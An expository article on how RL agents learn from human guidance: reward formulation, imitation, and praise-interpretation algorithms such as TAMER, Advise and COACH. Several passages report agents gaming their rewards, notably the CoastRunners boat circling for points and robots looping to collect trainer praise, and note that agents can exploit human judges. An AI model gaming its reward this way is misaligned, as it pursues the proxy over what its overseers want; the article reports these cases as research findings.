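# Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback, Preferences, Goals and Attention

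## Telling a learning agent what to do

Anyone who wants a machine to learn a task has to convey what counts as doing it well. Programmers have long done this by writing a formula that scores the machine's behaviour, or by having a person perform the task while the machine records every move. Since the early 2000s, researchers have also worked on lighter kinds of teaching, in which a person praises or criticises what the machine does, picks the better of two attempts, names the next goal, or shows where to look. Names for this work include "learning from human guidance" and "human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning". Most of the research concerns video games and robots, but its most familiar product is the chatbot, which companies train partly on people's choices between pairs of answers.

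An *agent* is a program or robot that observes a situation, acts, and changes its behaviour through learning. The person teaching it is the *trainer*, who usually has no expertise in machine learning.

### States, actions and rewards

*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) uses the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge as an example throughout its survey of human teaching signals. The game's first room can be simplified to an avatar at the foot of a ladder and a key at the top.

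The *state* s is the information relevant to the decision, here the picture on the screen, or the last few pictures so that motion is visible. An *action* a is one move of the joystick. The rules of the game produce the next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). A *policy* π is the rule by which the agent picks its actions, and π(a | s) is the probability that it picks a in state s. The *reward* r(s, a) is a number the agent receives after each action, such as 100 for grabbing the key and 0 for everything else. Researchers call this setup a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the current state captures everything about the past that affects what happens next.

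Rewards add up over time into the *return*, G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the *discount* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the avatar needs three actions (climb, climb, grab) and γ is 0.9, the return from the foot of the ladder is 0.9² × 100 = 81. Waiting one step first would reduce it to 72.9. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the agent's aim as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

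Three more quantities measure how good a situation or a move is. Suppose the agent climbs half the time and stands still half the time at the foot of the ladder, and always keeps climbing once it is on the ladder.

- The *state value* V(s) is the return to expect from state s when the agent follows its policy. At the foot of the ladder it comes to about 73.6.
- The *action value* Q(s, a) is the return to expect when the agent takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards: Q(s, a) = E[r(s, a) + γV(s′)], where E stands for the average over what might happen next. Climbing has a Q of 81, standing still a Q of about 66.3.
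- The *advantage* A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is how much better an action is than what the policy would do on average. Climbing has an advantage of about +7.4, standing still of about −7.4.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses chess to explain the distinction. V scores a position under a fixed way of playing, Q scores the position together with the next move, and the advantage is the move's gain over the player's habit. If training removes the avatar's hesitation, so that it always climbs, V rises to 81 and the advantage of climbing drops to zero, even though climbing is as good a move as before. This dependence on habit matters when deciding what praise measures.

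In *reinforcement learning* the agent improves its policy by trial and error. It acts, collects rewards, and shifts towards actions that led to higher returns. One common method, Q-learning, estimates Q for the best possible policy, now usually with a deep neural network, and then picks the action with the highest estimate. The agent also has to try actions with lower estimates, since otherwise it would never correct a wrong one, and a simple way to do this is to act at random a small fraction of the time. Learning is slow in the ladder room because every reward is zero until the agent gets the key, so at first it has no evidence that climbing onto the first rung was a good move. An agent may need millions of samples to learn a single video game, as Zhang, Torabi and colleagues noted in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), the shorter survey that preceded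 the one of 2021.

*Imitation learning* doesn't require a written reward function. A person performs the task, and the agent receives a *demonstration*, which is a list of states with the action the person took in each. Behavioural cloning uses this list to fit a policy that predicts the person's action from the state. A drone learned to follow forest trails this way from pictures taken by cameras mounted on a hiker, each labelled with the hiker's walking direction. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that makes the person's actions the best choices, then runs reinforcement learning on that function. This takes far more computing, because the method must solve a new reinforcement learning problem each time it revises the guessed reward. But the agent practises in the environment as it learns, and the resulting policy is often more robust.

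### Where written rewards and demonstrations fail

A reward function has to express as a formula something its designer would recognise on sight, and designers get this wrong. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players understand that the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the others, but they score points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes what happened when OpenAI researchers used the score as an agent's reward, assuming it would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the course, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

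The circling scored very well under the reward formula. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who described the case, blamed the habit of rewarding an easily measured proxy instead of what one actually wants, and suggested that a very small amount of evaluative feedback might have stopped the circling. That seems plausible, since no one watching would have approved of it. But they offered this as a guess and reported no test, and agents can also learn to exploit a human judge.

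Demonstrations avoid the formula but have other problems, the best studied of which is *compounding error*. A cloned policy has learned only from states that the demonstrator reached. One mistake takes the agent to a slightly unfamiliar state, where it is more likely to make another. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a policy that errs with probability ε on the demonstrator's states can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. Roughly, the first mistake can come at any of the T steps, with probability about ε each time, and in the worst case every later step goes wrong too. If ε is 1 percent and T is 100, the agent would average one mistake per run if mistakes didn't affect later steps, but in the worst case it could make 100, one at every step.

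Ross and colleagues showed the effect in a kart game on a track that floats in space. A person drove, and a simple controller learned to steer from the recordings. More laps of data did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and the controller learned little from them about recovering from a mistake. In their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the learner drives, the expert gives the right action for each state the learner reaches, and the learner is retrained on the old and new data together. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart no longer fell off. DAgger requires an expert who stays available to label situations that a competent driver would never have entered.

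How quickly errors compound depends on whether the actions are discrete or continuous. With discrete actions, such as button presses, the errors grow at most polynomially with the length of the task. With continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot arm, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that errors can grow exponentially if the learned policy is smooth and deterministic, even in systems that damp small disturbances. Policies that commit to several actions at a time can avoid this exponential growth, and sufficiently varied demonstrations also help.

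Compounding error may also get too much of the blame when cloned policies fail. People remember what they did a few seconds ago and act on it, whereas most cloned robot policies receive only the last frame or two of video. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared the two problems on a simulated furniture-assembly task by measuring how long a robot should follow its planned actions before looking again. Compounding error mattered, but the lack of memory had a much stronger effect.

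A person demonstrating a task also has to account for the robot's body. In *ARMADA*, Nechyporenko, Hoque and colleagues (2024) had 15 people do three tabletop tasks with their bare hands, such as pulling a tissue from a box, and replayed the motions on robot arms. When people moved naturally, the replay succeeded 1.3 percent of the time. When a headset showed them a virtual robot copying their hands as they moved, it succeeded 71.1 percent of the time. In a last round, the virtual robot was hidden again and people had to guess how it would respond. The replay then succeeded about a third of the time, so a good part of the gain seems to have come from what people had learned about the robot, and the rest from seeing it live.

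One common reason a robot can't reproduce a demonstration is that people naturally move too quickly for it to follow, according to Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026) in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*. With handheld grippers, no robot is present during the recording, so nobody discovers the problem until the replay. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *FeasibleCap* that each failure must then be diagnosed and the demonstration recorded again.

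People can't demonstrate some tasks, such as how a simulated creature with many joints and a non-human body should run. But they can still tell a good run from a bad one. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a sports coach, who can improve an athlete whom the coach could never match. Nearly everything in this field relies on the idea that judging a performance takes less skill than giving one.

### Four channels

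A *channel* is one kind of signal that a trainer can send. The usual grouping comes from the two surveys, which cover five kinds of guidance. Four of them need no recording of the trainer's actions as the main lesson:

| Channel | What the trainer sees | What the trainer sends | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative feedback | The agent at work, live | Good, bad or a score for what it has just done | Whenever the trainer has a verdict, at most once per action |
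| Preference | Two short segments of behaviour, side by side | Which of the two is better | Once per pair, when the learning program asks |
| Goal selection | The current situation | What to achieve next | Once per subtask |
| Attention signal | The scene, often while performing the task | Which parts of it matter | Continuously with an eye tracker, or once per marked scene |

The fifth kind is demonstrations without action labels, such as online videos of people cooking. The agent sees what happened and has to infer which actions caused it. Somebody still has to perform the task, so this belongs with imitation.

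In Montezuma's Revenge, a trainer giving evaluative feedback would press one key when the avatar jumps over a skull and another when it runs into one. The agent gets this feedback immediately, while the game's own points may be minutes away. A trainer giving preferences would watch two routes through the room and choose the shorter and safer one. Preferences are useful when a single step is hard to judge. For example, moving right may be better than moving down, but the trainer can only tell by seeing the whole route. A trainer choosing goals would tell the agent to reach the bottom of the ladder and let it choose the joystick movements.

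Attention differs from the other teaching signals because researchers have mostly recorded it from people who were already playing the game. Their eye movements show which objects on the screen they attend to, such as the skull and the ladder. This gaze data supplements a demonstration but doesn't replace it. A trainer can also mark the relevant object deliberately, without playing.

In The Gradient's *How to Train your Decision-Making AIs*, Ruohan Zhang, the surveys' first author, illustrates all four kinds of guidance with dog training. Zhang gives evaluative feedback by saying "good girl" right after the correct action, expresses a preference by showing the dog that the pad is better than the floor, sets a goal by pointing at the toy to fetch, and directs attention by teaching the dog to attend to what a finger points at. A trainer mostly can't demonstrate the correct action to a dog.

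### Information against effort

Both surveys describe the channels as different trade-offs between how much information a signal gives the agent and how much work it takes from the trainer. The information can be roughly estimated in bits. A verdict of good or bad carries at most one bit. A comparison also carries at most one bit, but it covers two whole segments, so the learner has to work out which of many actions made the difference. A choice among eight goals carries up to three bits. A demonstrator choosing among 16 joystick moves supplies up to four bits at every step, and one lap of the kart game gave the learner about 1,000 steering decisions. For comparison, five volunteers in *Residual Reward Models* (2025) taught a simulated robot to open a window by watching pairs of animations and pressing the left or right arrow key. The budget was 400 answers, 20 for every 10,000 steps of training.

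The amount of information can be misleading, though. The extra kart laps held plenty of information about states in which the learner already did well. Praise and comparisons are given on the agent's own behaviour, including its mistakes. To cover those mistakes, DAgger needed an expert to label the states the agent reached.

Effort is just as hard to measure. Zhang and colleagues report that preferences on as little as 1 percent of an agent's actions have been enough, but they warn that comparing two clips may take more time and thought than quickly judging one. Shorter clips let the trainer show more precisely what was good, but they interrupt the trainer more often. Equipment also affects the effort involved. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) finds that people who work with robots often give ratings through a simple screen interface,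 while demonstrations require cameras or force sensors and more processing afterwards. Recording gaze takes almost no extra effort from someone who is already demonstrating, but it requires an eye tracker or, with newer software, a webcam.

The tradeoff also depends on the task, so only side-by-side experiments can rank the channels. Goals are easy to state in navigation, where "go to the door" is enough. In Tetris, it's easier to place the block than to describe the goal. A trainer who names only the goal also leaves the agent to discover the movements by trial and error. An avatar can fall off a ladder a million times without harm, but a physical robot can't, so its trainers often end up demonstrating the movements.

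## How a learner can interpret praise and criticism

When a trainer presses the key for "good", the learning program receives a number, usually +1, and its designer has to decide what that number means. Researchers have tried four interpretations. The +1 can be a reward, which the agent adds to its other rewards. It can be the trainer's estimate of how well the action will turn out in the long run, which the agent should predict rather than sum. It can also be evidence that the action was right, or that it was better than what the agent usually does. Given the same key presses from the same trainer, the choice of interpretation can determine whether the agent finishes the task or goes round in circles.

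For example, suppose a robot starts at the foot of a ledge. It can reach the top in three steps up a ramp and the goal in two more, which ends the attempt, or *episode*. At the top, it can also drop off the edge and land back at the start. The trainer gives +1 for each of the five steps towards the goal and −1 for the drop. The robot gets +1 five times if it goes straight to the goal. If it climbs and drops instead, it gets +1, +1, +1, −1, and can then do it again.

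### Praise as reward

The simplest design puts the trainer's number where the reward function's number would go and runs ordinary reinforcement learning. In Q-learning, the agent takes action a in state s, receives feedback f, lands in state s′, and changes its estimate by the rule

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[f + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Each update moves the estimate towards the praise the agent has just received plus the discounted praise it can expect later. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the next state.

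A learner can treat praise and criticism as reward. Charles Isbell and colleagues tried this in 2001 with Cobot. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, describe Cobot as a software agent that operated in the text-based online community LambdaMOO and used its members' approval and disapproval as reward. In 2011, Patrick Pilarski and colleagues trained the controller of a prosthetic arm with +0.5 for good, −0.5 for bad and 0 for no feedback. According to Zhang and colleagues, the arm learned useful behaviour when the feedback was consistent and got worse when it wasn't.

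On the ledge, consistency doesn't help. Without discounting, the direct route earns 5 and then nothing more, because the episode is over. Each lap of the loop earns 2, so after three laps the looping robot is ahead. With γ = 0.99 the sums are:

- Direct route: 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴ ≈ 4.9
- Endless loop: (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² − 0.99³) / (1 − 0.99⁴) ≈ 50.8

The division in the second line adds up infinitely many laps, each worth 0.99⁴ times the lap before. A robot that maximises this return climbs and drops forever. As with the boat in CoastRunners, the robot learns correctly from rewards that define the wrong task. Here the rewards came from a trainer who praised every good step and criticised the only bad one, as most people would, rather than from a programmer's bad formula. The loop's return would stop being positive only if the trainer's criticism were about three times as strong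 as the praise.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone called such loops *positive circuits* and traced them to people's bias toward giving more positive feedback than negative.

### How far ahead to look

A robot that discounts the future more heavily escapes the loop. At γ = 0.75, the direct route is worth 3.05 and the loop 2.77. The two are equal at a γ of about 0.81. At γ = 0, the robot considers only the next number, so at the top it compares +1 for going on with −1 for dropping.

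Researchers had been lowering the discount factor γ for human trainers for years, apparently without noticing the pattern. Knox and Stone (2014) collected the values in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. When a programmer writes the reward, γ is rarely below 0.9, but Cobot's designers used 0.7, and two later projects with human trainers used 0.75. The prosthetic arm project used 0.99, but its time steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so praise due one second later still counted for only about 13 percent of its full value.

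To test the effect of γ, Knox and Stone had people train a simulated robot to navigate a grid of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Trainers pressed one key to give +1 and another to give −1. The program fitted a model of each trainer's feedback, treated the model as a reward function and recomputed the value of every square about 40 times per move. This kept the robot's behaviour close to the best possible under the trainer's feedback, so poor planning could not explain a failure. The robots did best at low γ, and performance fell sharply as γ approached 1. Most trainers (86.6 percent) had created at least one positive circuit. Among the robots with high γ, the successful ones had received the most negative feedback, which fits the positive-circuit explanation.

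A second solution is to let the robot keep earning rewards after it reaches the goal. In the *continuing* version of the task, the robot moves from the goal straight back to the start and carries on. On the ledge, the direct route then earns +1 at every step forever, which is worth 100 at γ = 0.99, compared with 50.8 for the loop. In the grid, this change made performance high at every γ below 1. Knox and Stone describe this as the first successful far-sighted learning from human reward.

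A robot that values future praise can learn where the goal is, and may find another way there when something blocks the usual path. If it considers only the next piece of feedback, it can learn a route but not its purpose, and its trainer has to micromanage. Two further tests on the data from the continuing task supported this.

The repair worked when the program could update every square in the 30-square grid many times per move. In a large task, though, an agent mostly updates the states near its current position. When Knox and Stone imposed that restriction, the surplus of positive feedback caused trouble again, even in the continuing version. The success in the small grid is therefore weak evidence that the repair would work in larger tasks.

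### Praise as a long-run value

Knox and Stone's best-known system, TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), does not add up future praise. A reward function usually scores only what has just happened, so the agent has to work out which earlier actions deserve the credit. A human trainer can see where an action leads and judges it accordingly. If the trainer's feedback already accounts for an action's later effects, an agent that also adds up future praise counts those effects twice.

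TAMER therefore learns a prediction Ĥ(s, a) of the number the trainer would give for action a in state s. When the trainer gives h, the prediction moves towards it:

Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α[h − Ĥ(s, a)].

This is the Q-learning rule with γ set to 0. In each state, the agent picks the action with the highest prediction. TAMER skips the update when the trainer is silent. In fast tasks, it spreads each signal over the last few actions to allow for the trainer's reaction time.

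Suppose that α is 0.2, that every prediction starts at 0, and that the robot on the ledge happens to drop the first time it reaches the top. The trainer's −1 lowers the prediction for dropping to −0.2. The next time, the untried step forward has the higher prediction, 0, so the robot takes it, earns +1, and the prediction for that step rises to 0.2. The praise on the ramp never enters the comparison, so the robot has no reason to loop. This is also why TAMER mostly works without random exploration, because criticism lowers a bad action's prediction below those of its alternatives, and the agent then tries one of them.

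Knox and Stone tested TAMER with nine people who trained it to play Tetris. The trainers judged where each piece landed by pressing one key for good and another for bad. By the third game of their third run, their agents were clearing about 66 lines per game on average. When Knox and Stone ran Sarsa, a standard reinforcement learning method, it reached about 30 lines per game after hundreds of games. Methods that search directly for a good policy learned nothing in their first 100 to 500 games but eventually did far better than TAMER, clearing hundreds of thousands of lines. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

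In a second task, 19 people trained a simulated car to rock back and forth between two hills until it had enough speed to reach the top. For the first five episodes, their agents did better than a version of Sarsa tuned for performance over 20 episodes. After those five, the two were about equal. The four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen or slightly better. Four is a small sample, but the result is consistent with the main attraction of this channel, that it requires little of the trainer.

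TAMER makes the strong assumption that the number a trainer gives an action stays fixed, apart from noise and slow drift, however well the agent is doing. Knox and Stone already suspected in 2009 that this was wrong because trainers raise their standards as the agent improves. Their remedy was a model that gives more weight to newer data.

### Praise as evidence about the right action

In *Policy Shaping* (2013), Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues objected to converting praise and criticism into rewards at all. A designer can't tell from "yes, that's right" whether to add 1 or 100 to the agent's reward. In their experiments, the best amount depended on the game and on how reliable the teacher was.

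Their algorithm, Advise, treats each "right" or "wrong" as a label that is correct with probability C. Let Δ be the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones. The probability that the action is right is then

P = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

If C is 0.8, each net approval multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4. After two net approvals for going on at the top of the ledge, the odds are 16 to 1, and P = 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 0.94. Two net disapprovals for dropping give that action a P of about 0.06. A trainer with C = 0.5 is guessing, so P stays at one half however many labels the trainer gives. Griffith and colleagues also assume that each state has only one right action, so praise for one action counts against the others.

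Advise works alongside ordinary reinforcement learning from the task's own rewards. The agent keeps two sets of probabilities, one from its experience of the task and one from the trainer's labels. It multiplies them and rescales the products to add up to 1. If the probability of going on rather than dropping is 25 percent from experience and 94 percent from the labels, the agent goes on about 84 percent of the time. As experience accumulates, it can outweigh a few mistaken labels. The labels themselves can't create a loop, because the agent never adds the approvals on the ramp to the score for dropping.

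Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with *reward shaping*, which adds the feedback to the task's own reward. They tested both methods on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated teacher. They scored each method by its improvement over an agent learning alone, as a fraction of the largest possible improvement. When the teacher labelled every action correctly, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, compared with 0.54 and 0.11 for reward shaping. Here too, the added reward could trap the agent in a loop. In Frogger, this could happen with any reward above 1 per approval when feedback was rare or unreliable, so the researchers had to keep it at 1. In Pac-Man, the avatar shuttled between two neighbouring squares until the ghost chased it away.

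When the teacher labelled half of the actions and was right 80 percent of the time, Advise was still the best method in Frogger. In Pac-Man, however, it scored 0.13, while a method that gives praised actions a bonus when the agent chooses what to do scored 0.25. That method needs retuning for each task. In a larger Frogger with 33,360 states, its old settings had almost no effect, but Advise still helped.

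Advise needs only an estimate of C, the probability that the teacher's feedback is correct. If the estimate is much too low, the agent ignores good advice. When the researchers set it at 0.55 for a teacher who was right 80 percent of the time, the agent learned about as slowly as it did alone. If the estimate is too high, a few wrong labels can make the agent settle on a bad action, although overestimating C sped up learning in these two games. The experiments did not use real trainers, whose C would not be known in advance.

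Zhang and colleagues list Advise under feedback as reward, whereas Griffith and colleagues wrote that feedback is a label on the action, *not* an evaluative reward. They disagree because they use different criteria. Zhang and colleagues classify feedback by whether the trainer rates only the current decision or also forecasts what will follow, and a "right" or "wrong" rates the current decision, as a reward does. Griffith and colleagues classify it by what the algorithm does with the number, and Advise never sums it over time. The second criterion seems more useful for predicting how an agent will behave, since the summing causes the loop. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) separates methods that add to a reward or replace it from guidance that works beside it, and Advise fits the last description best.

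The term "policy shaping" adds to the confusion because papers use it for different things. It is the name of Griffith and colleagues' approach, but some papers use it for animal trainers' practice of rewarding a rough attempt and later punishing it, and *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) applies it to COACH, the method described next.

### Praise as a comparison with current behaviour

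Reward, TAMER and Advise all assume that an action deserves the same feedback whoever performs it. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* by recruiting people online to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. After each step, the participant gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to +50 (praise).

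The dog ignored all of it, because the researchers had fixed its behaviour in advance. In the third and last episode every dog took the same mediocre route, which avoided the green squares but wasn't the shortest. Only the first two episodes differed. Some participants had seen the dog walk straight through the green squares, some had seen the mediocre route twice, and others had seen a perfect performance. The researchers compared the feedback for the first step of the last episode:

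| The dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad, so the last episode is an improvement | +9.8 | +24 |
| Mediocre, so nothing has changed | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good, so the last episode is a decline | −10.8 | −18 |

Trainers praised or criticized the same step from the same square depending on what the dog had done before. MacGlashan and colleagues call such feedback *policy-dependent*. Earlier studies had also found that trainers praise less as an agent improves, but fatigue could explain that decline. It can't explain why the same step drew praise in some cases and criticism in others after equally long sessions.

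MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that the advantage, an action's gain over the agent's current habit, is a good model of what people give. Suppose that reaching the goal beyond the ledge is worth 100 and γ is 0.9. The advantages at the top then depend on how often the robot already goes on:

| How often the robot goes on | Advantage of going on | Advantage of dropping |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +23.0 | −23.0 |
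| 90% | +3.3 | −29.8 |
| 100% | 0 | −31.0 |

Praise for the right step fades to nothing as the robot masters it, while relapses draw slightly more criticism than before. Professional animal trainers learn to do this deliberately and call it diminishing returns. Fading praise also removes the loop. Once the robot has the right habit, no action in any state has a positive advantage, so the robot gains nothing by going round again.

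The dog experiment supports policy dependence better than it supports this formula. A dog that repeats its usual mediocre step has an advantage of zero, yet people gave it −18.3 on average, and they were no harsher on the dog that had got worse. Perhaps people judge both the change and the step itself, or perhaps they were annoyed with a dog that had ignored two episodes of instruction.

COACH, short for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans", builds the advantage into the learning rule. An ordinary actor-critic method has two parts: the actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much better or worse each step went than expected. That estimate equals the advantage on average. COACH leaves out the critic and uses the trainer's feedback f in its place:

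θ ← θ + α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a).

θ stands for the adjustable numbers that determine the policy, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that makes action a more likely. Praise moves θ in that direction, and criticism moves it the other way. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the agent trying some actions less often than others. Silence counts as f = 0, so it changes nothing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) uses the same rule with a deep network.

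If the robot on the ledge starts undecided and α is 1, a +1 for going on raises the probability of going on from 50 to 73 percent, and a second +1 raises it to 82 percent. If the first feedback were instead a −1 for dropping, the probability of going on would also rise from 50 to 73 percent. This form of the rule has no term for future praise, so the robot learns to go on.

MacGlashan and colleagues also tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds from camera images. One of the researchers used a game controller to train it to perform five behaviours, such as following a ball and driving back and forth between a ball and a cylinder. Each took less than two minutes to teach. With TAMER, the robot learned the three simpler behaviours but kept forgetting old lessons as it learned new ones, and it failed to learn the two that the trainer built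 up from parts. Because the only trainer was an expert who knew the method, the experiment is more a demonstration than a measurement of how well COACH works.

The researchers isolated one reason for the forgetting. They trained the TAMER robot with many rapid rewards to stay still when it saw the ball, and then to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. When shown both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once, it drove off. The rapid rewards had built up a high prediction for staying, and the single reward was lower than that prediction, so the update reduced it. With made-up numbers, if TAMER predicts 4 for staying and 3.5 for driving, a reward of 1 at a learning rate of 0.2 lowers the prediction for staying to 3.4, below the one for driving. Under COACH, any positive feedback makes the action more likely.

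The dog experiment shows why this failure matters. If people naturally praise less as an agent improves, a TAMER agent will sometimes mistake their satisfaction for disappointment. The choice between interpreting feedback as reward or as advantage also arises when people compare two clips instead of scoring single actions.

### When the interpretation is wrong

To see how much a mismatch hurts learning, MacGlashan and colleagues gave each of three learners three kinds of simulated feedback, running each combination 99 times. The task was to reach a goal on an 8-by-5 grid, with the start and goal at two corners of the same edge and six squares to avoid between them.

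- *Task feedback* was an ordinary reward: +5 at the goal, −1 on a forbidden square and 0 everywhere else.
- *Action feedback* scored each move by itself: +1 for any move that the best policy would make, with the same +5 and −1 as before.
- *Improvement feedback* was the advantage of each move over the learner's current policy.

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Learns best | Can fail to learn | Poor, unless feedback also reaches earlier actions |
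| Action | Fails | Learns best | Nearly as good as TAMER |
| Improvement | Slow and erratic; 14% of runs still poor after 100 episodes | Very poor at first; 29% of runs never improve | Learns best |

Each learner outperformed the others when given the kind of feedback it was designed for. Q-learning failed with action feedback because of the same ledge problem. The agent can step forward for +1, step back for 0, and repeat. At the γ of 0.99 used here, this loop is worth about 50, while walking to the goal is worth about 12. COACH was the most robust across the three kinds of feedback, but with task feedback it needed an *eligibility trace*, a fading record of recent actions that lets one signal change the probability of several of them.

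The feedback in these simulations was clean and came from a formula, so the results show what happens when a learner misinterprets feedback, but not how often this would happen with real trainers. The results also depend on details of the set-up. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar comparison on a 10-by-10 grid. TAMER again failed when the feedback was a one-step reward, but Q-learning did well even when the feedback was 1 for a right action and 0 for a wrong one.

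The same researchers found that COACH wrongly ignores the discount γ and treats a distant reward as worth as much as an immediate one. In their example, an agent can go left for a total reward of about 14 that arrives late, or right for about 10 that arrives immediately. With γ below 0.6 the agent should go right, but COACH still goes left. Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies each update by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the episode began, and lets feedback reach back to the start of the episode. They proved that it converges whether the trainer gives rewards, right-or-wrong labels or advantages.

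In the proof for labels, the right policy receives a 1 at every step forever. This is true in a continuing task but not on the ledge, where a robot that takes the direct route receives five 1s and stops, for a discounted total of 4.9 at γ = 0.99. A looping robot would receive three 1s and a 0 on every lap, for a total of about 75. E-COACH maximises the discounted sum of whatever fixed numbers it receives, so with this trainer it would also learn to loop. Ordinary COACH runs the same risk when its traces are long. A trainer whose praise actually fades as the robot improves protects both methods.

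## What human trainers give in practice

TAMER, Advise and COACH all learn from a rating attached to one action in one state. A person watching a moving agent rarely gives such clean feedback. The key press comes a second or more after the action, many actions get no rating, praise outnumbers criticism, some ratings are wrong, and a trainer may rate the same behaviour differently ten minutes later. Researchers have proposed a fix for each problem, but most of the fixes assume something about how people give feedback that isn't true of every trainer.

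### Late ratings

In the Atari game Bowling, the player moves an avatar up or down, releases the ball and can make it curve once on its way to the pins. People training an agent to play tend to wait for the pins to fall before they press a key to give feedback. The pins fall two to four seconds after the throw, and an agent that acts 20 times a second takes 40 to 80 actions in that time.

Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, dealt with this by assuming a probability density f for the delay between an action and the trainer's rating of it. Each recent action gets a weight, which is the probability that the trainer meant the rating for that action. If the action lasted from time t₁ to t₂ and the rating arrived at time t₃, the weight is

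w = ∫ f(t) dt, taken from t₃ − t₂ to t₃ − t₁.

The program then adjusts its prediction Ĥ(s, a) to reduce w[Ĥ(s, a) − h]², so a rating h has twice as much influence on the prediction for an action with twice the weight w.

Suppose an agent acts once a second and the trainer presses "good" just as an action ends. One option is a uniform density between 0.2 and 4 seconds, which has a height of 1/3.8 everywhere in that range. Another is a gamma density with shape 2 and scale 0.28 seconds, which Knox and Stone had suggested and which peaks at about 0.3 seconds. The weights come out very differently:

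| When the action happened | Weight, uniform density | Weight, gamma density |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 s before the rating | 21% | 87% |
| 1–2 s before | 26% | 12% |
| 2–3 s before | 26% | 0.6% |
| 3–4 s before | 26% | less than 0.1% |

The gamma density gives almost no credit to a throw that happened between two and three seconds before the key press. Warnell and colleagues tried both densities with real trainers, nine for the uniform and eight for the gamma, and the agents learned better with the uniform one. The gamma density describes people's reaction times sensibly, but these trainers were waiting for a result, so the right density depends on the task as well as the person.

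*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* uses a cruder method in Deep COACH, its deep-network version of COACH. Deep COACH shifts each rating back by one time step, about a second, and spreads it over earlier steps, with each weight 0.35 times the one before (1, 0.35, 0.12 and so on). The original COACH robot shifted ratings by only 0.2 seconds.

### Fifteen minutes of training

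Deep TAMER was the first version of TAMER to learn from raw screen images. A network that reads images has tens of thousands of adjustable numbers, far too many to set with a few hundred ratings given by key press. So Warnell and colleagues first trained most of the network without ratings, teaching it to compress screen images from random play into 100 numbers and reconstruct the images from those numbers. The trainer's ratings then only had to adjust a small network on top. The program also stored every rating and kept learning from it for the rest of the session.

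Nine people each played two games of Bowling, practised giving feedback for ten minutes and then trained a fresh agent for fifteen. On average, the agents overtook their trainers after seven minutes. By the end they had also passed the professional game tester whose scores researchers used as a human benchmark. All nine agents at least matched their trainers, and six outplayed them. The original TAMER, which uses a simple linear model, learned nothing useful from the same images. Neither did two standard deep reinforcement learning programs of the time, even after 50 million steps or more.

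This is the best-known evidence that people can teach what they can't do well themselves, though the trainers were close to beginners and the researchers tested only one game. Bowling also suits this kind of teaching unusually well, because anyone can see how many pins fell and a good throw takes only a few correct decisions.

Deep COACH needed even less feedback. Its agents learned to walk to a gold block in Minecraft, and to patrol the edge of a room, after 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 ratings. The designers kept the probabilities of different actions close to equal so that one or two ratings would visibly change what the agent did. They reasoned that a trainer who sees no effect gets frustrated and gives up. Deep TAMER needed many more ratings before its behaviour changed at all, and it sometimes forgot what it had learned and never recovered. However, the only two trainers had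 also written the paper, and they had slowed the game down to give themselves time to respond.

### What silence means

COACH, TAMER and Advise ignore actions that get no rating. But when a dog trainer gives treats for correct tricks and does nothing after wrong ones, doing nothing is also feedback. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, set out to measure how often people teach this way.

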